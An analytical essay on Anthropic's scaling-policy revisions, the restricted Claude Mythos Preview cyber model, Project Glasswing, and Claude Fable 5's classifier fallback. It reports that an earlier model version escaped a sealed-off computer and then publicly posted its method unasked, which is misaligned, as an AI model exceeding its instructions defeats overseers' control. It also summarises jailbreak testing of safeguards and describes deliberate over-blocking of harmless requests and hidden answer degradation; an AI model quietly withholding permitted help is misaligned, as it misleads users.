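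Version 3.0 made that reasoning central to the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two columns of safeguards, one for what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the safeguards in the industry column. Opus 4's protections are in the company column, and Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving them. Version 3.0 therefore left the existing biology block in place and changed what would happen at higher levels of danger, where Anthropic had never finished defining the safeguards.

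### What replaced the commitment to pause

Anthropic now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. The report must explain how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

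Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) through a chain of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

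Anthropic must get an outside review whenever a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also require a review of any report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals with dates. The company doesn't treat them as hard commitments, but it grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the chemical and biological classifiers that would match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October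 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the non-binding target still produced a specific piece of safety work on time.

The commitments closest to the old pause are in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
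- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's two promises to delay leave out the most important case. Suppose Anthropic has two rivals with equally powerful models, one with good safeguards and one with poor ones. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all its competitors are safe. A developer under competitive pressure is likely to be in roughly this position.

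The burden of proof has also moved. Anthropic had to add safeguards to Opus 4 because it didn't know whether the model was dangerous, but under the appendix it doesn't have to delay if it doesn't know enough about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

Some readers of version 3.0 thought Anthropic would now pause only in the scenarios it listed. Anthropic corrected this reading with version 3.1, explaining that it had always been free to stop development whenever it saw fit. The policy now adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to improve safety. But outsiders can't use this wording to make Anthropic pause, because the company could consider a pause, decide against it, and still comply.

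### Moving the thresholds

A developer can also relax a scaling policy by changing the threshold at which its safeguards apply, without changing the safeguards themselves. Two of the 2026 revisions moved thresholds, and the change to the weapons threshold made it looser in some ways and stricter in others.

Until May 2026, the higher weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately well-funded team with expert support cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the damage requirement to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it also required the model to replace scarce expertise. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to get from designing the pathogen or chemical to releasing it, without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. A model that halved the time such a specialist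 needed might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the new wording tracks the threat better. The change is hard to call a simple loosening, because it made one requirement easier to meet and the other harder.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. Anthropic worries that AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It was unclear whether that meant doubling the progress or doubling the researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, models gain a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one,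 a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

Version 3.4 made the test of pace harder to meet. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped with research was a factor of 9 a year, and that progress would by now have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI tools are keeping it at 9. The tools have then doubled the pace, because two years of progress at a factor of 3 multiply to 9. That was enough under version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest earlier rate, which in this example means a factor of 81 a year. Anthropic argued that a steady trend held up by AI might stay steady, and that it wanted to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

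If the purpose was to avoid crossing the threshold, it didn't work for long. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear when the rule on outside review of highly capable models begins to apply, because the determination in the prospectus was about models Anthropic didn't yet have.

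### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it handled the same uncertainty much as Anthropic had, treating the product as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

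The April 2025 version also covers what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

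Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, these cover misuse in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as AI research and models that might resist human control. The company runs early-warning tests to catch a model before it reaches a level, then reviews a written safety case before release. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

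OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these as written. It applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, and it requires OpenAI to stay safer than that rival. Google DeepMind's sentence sets no such conditions. Anthropic's version 3.0 doesn't depend on a rival acting first, because its industry column was never binding on the company, but Anthropic has to publish its reasoning and get the Trust's approval if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Companies that each reserve the right to follow a less careful competitor could still lower one another's standards. If each of three developers promises only to stay slightly safer than the worst of the others, one careless release lowers the standard for the rest.

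### Did Anthropic give way or learn something?

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0 when it published the policy. The thresholds were vaguer than it had expected, which made it harder to persuade governments that a model had crossed one. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic rejected the option of defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

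The other reason was competition. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, they would set the pace of development and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that the new policy left Anthropic much less constrained by its own rules.

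Kaplan's argument depends on what the other companies would do. A pause by a leading developer might shame rivals into stopping, or give governments the clear signal that Anthropic says it lacked. It might also only lose the developer customers to its rivals. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different concern, telling TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. The Opus 4 release supports this, because a threshold forced Anthropic to act even though nobody could interpret it with confidence. A risk report every few months requires the company to explain its decisions, but the company can become slightly more lenient with each report.

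In October 2026, after a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode listed nine signs that the company was drifting from its principles. They included version 3.0 of the responsible scaling policy and a separate compliance framework that he said had no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both documents needed flexibility. He cited costly choices as evidence against drift, including strict biology filters, support for California's AI safety law and the delayed release of Mythos. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He thinks the company can be the best of the available developers and still fall well short of what the situation needs.

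The revisions should be judged separately. The changes in version 2.0 came mostly from experience. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Teams were rushing to meet a three-month deadline, so Anthropic extended it to six months. The longer interval was more convenient for the company, but it could point to a specific problem with the old one.

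Dropping the commitment to pause is harder to defend as a lesson from experience. Two and a half years of practice had shown Anthropic that the thresholds were vague, which is a reason to write better ones or rely more on judgement, but not to proceed when the company judges its safeguards inadequate. Anthropic justified proceeding by citing competition, but the footnote in version 2.0 already let it lower its safeguards if a reckless rival got ahead. A better argument is that Anthropic could not reach the highest security levels on its own, so the old policy could have stopped it indefinitely over a problem only governments could fix. Even so, it could have kept the promise to pause and listed specific safeguards as exceptions. Instead, it openly gave way to pressure that it expected but had not yet faced.

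Anthropic then paused anyway, at least in part. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Training had also been delayed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei still calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it down and proposes laws that would apply to every leading developer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

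The announcement counts against the idea that Anthropic abandoned the old commitment so that it would never have to slow down. But the company chose when and on what terms to pause, and it can choose when to resume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan, so we can infer little from the pause about what the company would do if its investors objected.

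## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given only to chosen organisations

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything comparable.

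Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require it to restrict access to the model. The *System Card* (2026) covers the dangers Anthropic assesses under the policy, including biological weapons and automated AI research, and concludes that catastrophic risk remained low. A footnote adds that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy. Anthropic made that decision on its own judgement because of concerns about cybersecurity.

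### What the model could do

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an *exploit*, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner never allowed. Mythos Preview did well on tests of both. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, it solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, so the test was too easy to measure the model's full ability. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

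The jump was much larger for exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, according to a company post quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). But the test was easier than a real attack. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already patched.

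Outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a job they thought would take an expert over ten hours. It was the first model to finish, but the network had no active defences. The model failed a second simulated attack, on the systems that run industrial equipment. By late May, the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview could complete both of the Institute's simulated attacks.

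The model also found flaws in software in use. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about that old.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by simulating attacks. The terms limited them to cybersecurity, although the model was just as capable at ordinary programming.

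Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Running an agent that read two million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would cost $75. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually. It would first need safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it would test on a less dangerous Opus model. This condition is at least about the risk, but Anthropic didn't name a test result that would satisfy it, so the company would also decide when the safeguards were good enough.

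Partners could access the model through Anthropic or three cloud providers. Amazon's service offered it in one region, only to organisations on an initial allow-list, and Amazon's account teams contacted those organisations directly, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Partners faced very few limits on how they used the model. Anthropic's classifiers flagged three kinds of request: those that are almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm; risky dual-use work, such as developing exploits; and everyday dual-use work, such as looking for flaws. They didn't block any of these. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second. Glasswing's scoped permission therefore loosened a safeguard, and it relied heavily on vetting the partners.

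The model itself was another risk. During testing, an earlier version followed an instruction to break out of a sealed-off computer and message a researcher. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic reported no severe incidents of this kind with the final version.

### A group gets in without permission

Members of a private Discord group began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed the model's web address. Bloomberg checked the story through screenshots and a live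 demonstration, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it two weeks after the launch.

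At least two things seem to have gone wrong. The contractor's environment could reach a model that most of its users did not need, and access was protected partly by a guessable address instead of an identity check. Monitoring may also have failed, since Anthropic said it was responding to a report. Its classifiers looked for dangerous requests, and people merely trying the model out might not have made any.

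David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. As an invented example, if 50 organisations each give the model to 100 people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, Anthropic should expect five leaks a year, or 20 with 200 organisations.

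Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model if a Discord group could get it. He was guessing at how easy the break-in was, and he offered no evidence of a second break-in. As far as anyone has reported, the group did not take the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

### Pressure to let more organisations in

The US government was also seeking wider access to Mythos when Amodei met officials at the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But the government had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring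 back Anthropic* (2026).

The White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give the model to roughly 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. An administration official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

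A shortage of computing power would be a practical reason to keep the group small, but it is unrelated to whether the next 70 organisations could be trusted.

About five weeks later, Anthropic expanded access well beyond its original plan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The company said it had worked closely with the US government in the preceding weeks, and didn't mention the earlier objection. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

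Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access, which was sensible after the break-in. It chose them based mainly on how much harm an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to help them, but it doesn't mean they can keep the model safe. Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, pointed out that organisations cleared to use such tools "become high-value targets".

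The expansion didn't meet Anthropic's condition for a general release. The company wrote on 2 June that it didn't have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It still released a public version, Claude Fable 5, a week later. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger trusted access programme.

### Caution or marketing?

Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement. But he thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of major open-source projects had recently told him and others how good AI-written security reports had become.

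In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test skill at building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch found that sceptics who saw little difference between the two models were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

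Epoch was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 well-known organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but so could Anthropic's credits, which paid for a great deal of searching. One counterexample was curl, heavily checked software that transfers data over the internet. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found just one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch concluded that the model's advantages here were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

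These findings support the restriction more than they support the publicity. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building exploits, the skill attackers most need and would have gained from a general release. Defenders could already find many flaws with public models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts the decision with OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-2. OpenAI couldn't predict that model's effects, he argues, while Anthropic knew quite specifically what attackers would do with Mythos Preview.

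Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, though that wouldn't by itself make the restriction wrong. It gave up sales by withholding the model, but it got a lot of attention and closer relationships with some of the world's largest companies.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

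Outsiders can follow only a different set of flaws, those that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software and reports to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the first public count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count. The later figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
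|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that Garrity used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's 629 includes every case where a patch appeared after its report, even if the maintainer never replied. KIberblick also notes that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix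 in their own products. So 217 probably undercounts open-source repairs, and both figures undercount Glasswing's total fixes.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers would ignore trivial flaws but would also have little chance to use serious ones that defenders found and fixed first. His earlier comparison of severity ratings, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more informative. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

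Human review is the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead maintainer assessed 34 such reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

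Accurate reports can also burden maintainers. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, describes receiving 372 reports at one in the morning and finding no false positives. He runs the project alone as a hobby, and its rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders "a head start". The premise is that other developers will soon build models as good as Mythos Preview, and that attackers will get hold of one. Until then, defenders can use Mythos Preview to look for the flaws those attackers would find. If they fix these in time, attackers will have fewer to exploit. Defenders would not have had this head start if Anthropic had released the model generally or shelved it.

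For any particular flaw, this works only if

time to find + time to check + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers catch up

Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw after four weeks and takes 13 weeks to check and report it. The maintainer then needs two weeks to write a patch, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws. A browser that updates itself within a week has the patch after 20 weeks. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter may take another 13 weeks to install it, for a total of 32 weeks.

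Other developers may match Mythos within about seven months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. Epoch's trend line points to roughly the same month. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. The hospital's patch would arrive just too late by IAPS's estimate, but in good time if other companies take the full 12 months.

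The argument also depends on defenders and attackers finding the same flaws. If they found different ones, fixing the defenders' list would do little to protect anyone. Some evidence suggests that searches do overlap. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and Garrity thinks other people are increasingly finding the same flaws while reports wait. Anthropic seems to agree. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it cut the time before it publishes details of a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. The new deadline applies from 2027 and was set because AI makes rediscovery more likely, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Overlap makes each repair more valuable, but it also gives defenders less time to make it.

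Patches also create a risk, because once a flaw is public, attackers can target anyone who hasn't updated. IAPS cites data showing that the average time from disclosure to a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. It also cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial systems, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. A burst of newly published flaws could temporarily increase the risk to the slowest of them. Anthropic acknowledges that this interim period "presents new risks".

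AI might speed up the repairs. Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but those businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six severe and complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. Skilled engineers, who are already in short supply, still have to check the patches.

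Withholding the model delayed attackers for as long as the lead lasted, which would have had some value even if nobody had patched anything. The further benefit to defenders varied by organisation, and large software companies with their own engineers and automatic updates could use the time well. IAPS supported early access for defenders but warned that Glasswing was leaving out the makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens, and doing too little for open-source maintainers. The June expansion brought in power and water organisations. Anthropic did not announce a dedicated 11-firm programme for industrial systems until October (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*), when six of the seven months that IAPS had estimated had passed.

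## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of permissions

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a comparable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to every customer but passed requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those restrictions removed, and only Project Glasswing's partners could use it. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company switched off both forms for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, which Anthropic has since loosened several times.

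### How the split worked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so every difference between them lies in the system around the model. Safety classifiers check users' requests to Fable and its answers. If they flag something related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. The same happens when a request looks like part of an attempt at *distillation*, which is training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic feared that distillers would release the copy without safeguards.

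Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is why Anthropic could let it answer them. But the fallback only withholds the stronger model's additional capabilities. Anyone can still use Opus 4.8 for a harmful task if it is capable of the task and its own safeguards let the request through.

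Anthropic planned to lift different blocks on Mythos 5 for different users. Glasswing's partners got the model without the cybersecurity blocks, while selected biologists were to get a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity ones. Both forms cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The biology block was much broader than the one on Claude Opus 4, which had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow block was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes to a simple virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of its outer shell. It beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained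 for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### What the tests before launch showed

A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that its safeguards weren't strong enough for a general release. At launch, it considered them strong enough after months of work, and it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the final month. The last test results may have arrived during that week, but Anthropic didn't explain in the launch announcement what had changed.

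Anthropic published some evidence about the safeguards. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. One external partner sent Fable harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Each request was a single message, though, and a patient attacker would hold a longer conversation.

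The UK's AI Security Institute got further, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. According to a summary of the system card by the think tank CNAS (2026), the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, but the result suggests that the skill of the testers matters more than the number of hours. A thousand hours is also little testing for a model that Anthropic was about to give to hundreds of millions of people, since 25 people work that many hours in a week.

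Anthropic thought that nobody could prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop an attack before it spread. It needed records to do this, so it began to require that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic from businesses and through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it.

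Retention matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting at least one through. But staff who can see the whole month's requests may notice the many failed attempts, a pattern that no single request would show.

In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That average is a poor guide to how often fallback affects people who work on the blocked subjects. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later published a list of what its classifiers should block, which included incident response among the benign uses they should let through.

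### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic had expected such mistakes and accepted them. Its list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's network, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
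| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow |

A classifier can't place every request correctly. If Anthropic drew the line exactly where harmful requests begin, the classifier would let some of them through, so Anthropic drew it well short of that point. It calls the gap the *safety margin*. As a result, even harmless requests go to Opus 4.8 if they look a little suspicious.

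The margin also weakens jailbreaks. A minor trick may get a user past the classifier, but only for requests within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

A classifier with a wide margin can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 19,998 harmless ones, or about 200 false positives for every correct block.

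With a narrower margin, the same classifier might catch 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones. The wide margin stops four more harmful requests, but for each of those four it also blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the four requests are. Annoying 18,000 users to stop four phishing emails would be absurd, but it is justified if one of the four requests could help start an epidemic, particularly as the fallback still gives those users an answer.

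Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad biology block on the grounds that the alternative was to delay Fable for weeks or months until Anthropic had a better classifier. This is reasonable, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch, and everyone else got a better model. Anthropic also began selling Fable sooner.

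### The limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of restriction, meant to limit its help with building frontier language models, including the systems that train one model across many chips. Anthropic wrote in the system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable itself would answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training.

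Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models sooner, without equally good safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

One argument for secrecy is that a user who knows about a block can reword the request until it works. But secrecy also causes serious problems. An engineer whose training code runs slowly can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened its answer. People the classifier flags by mistake don't know to complain, so the company doesn't learn of the mistakes, and outsiders can't check the 0.03% estimate. The restriction also happened to protect Anthropic from competition, and the company uses the phrase "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card.

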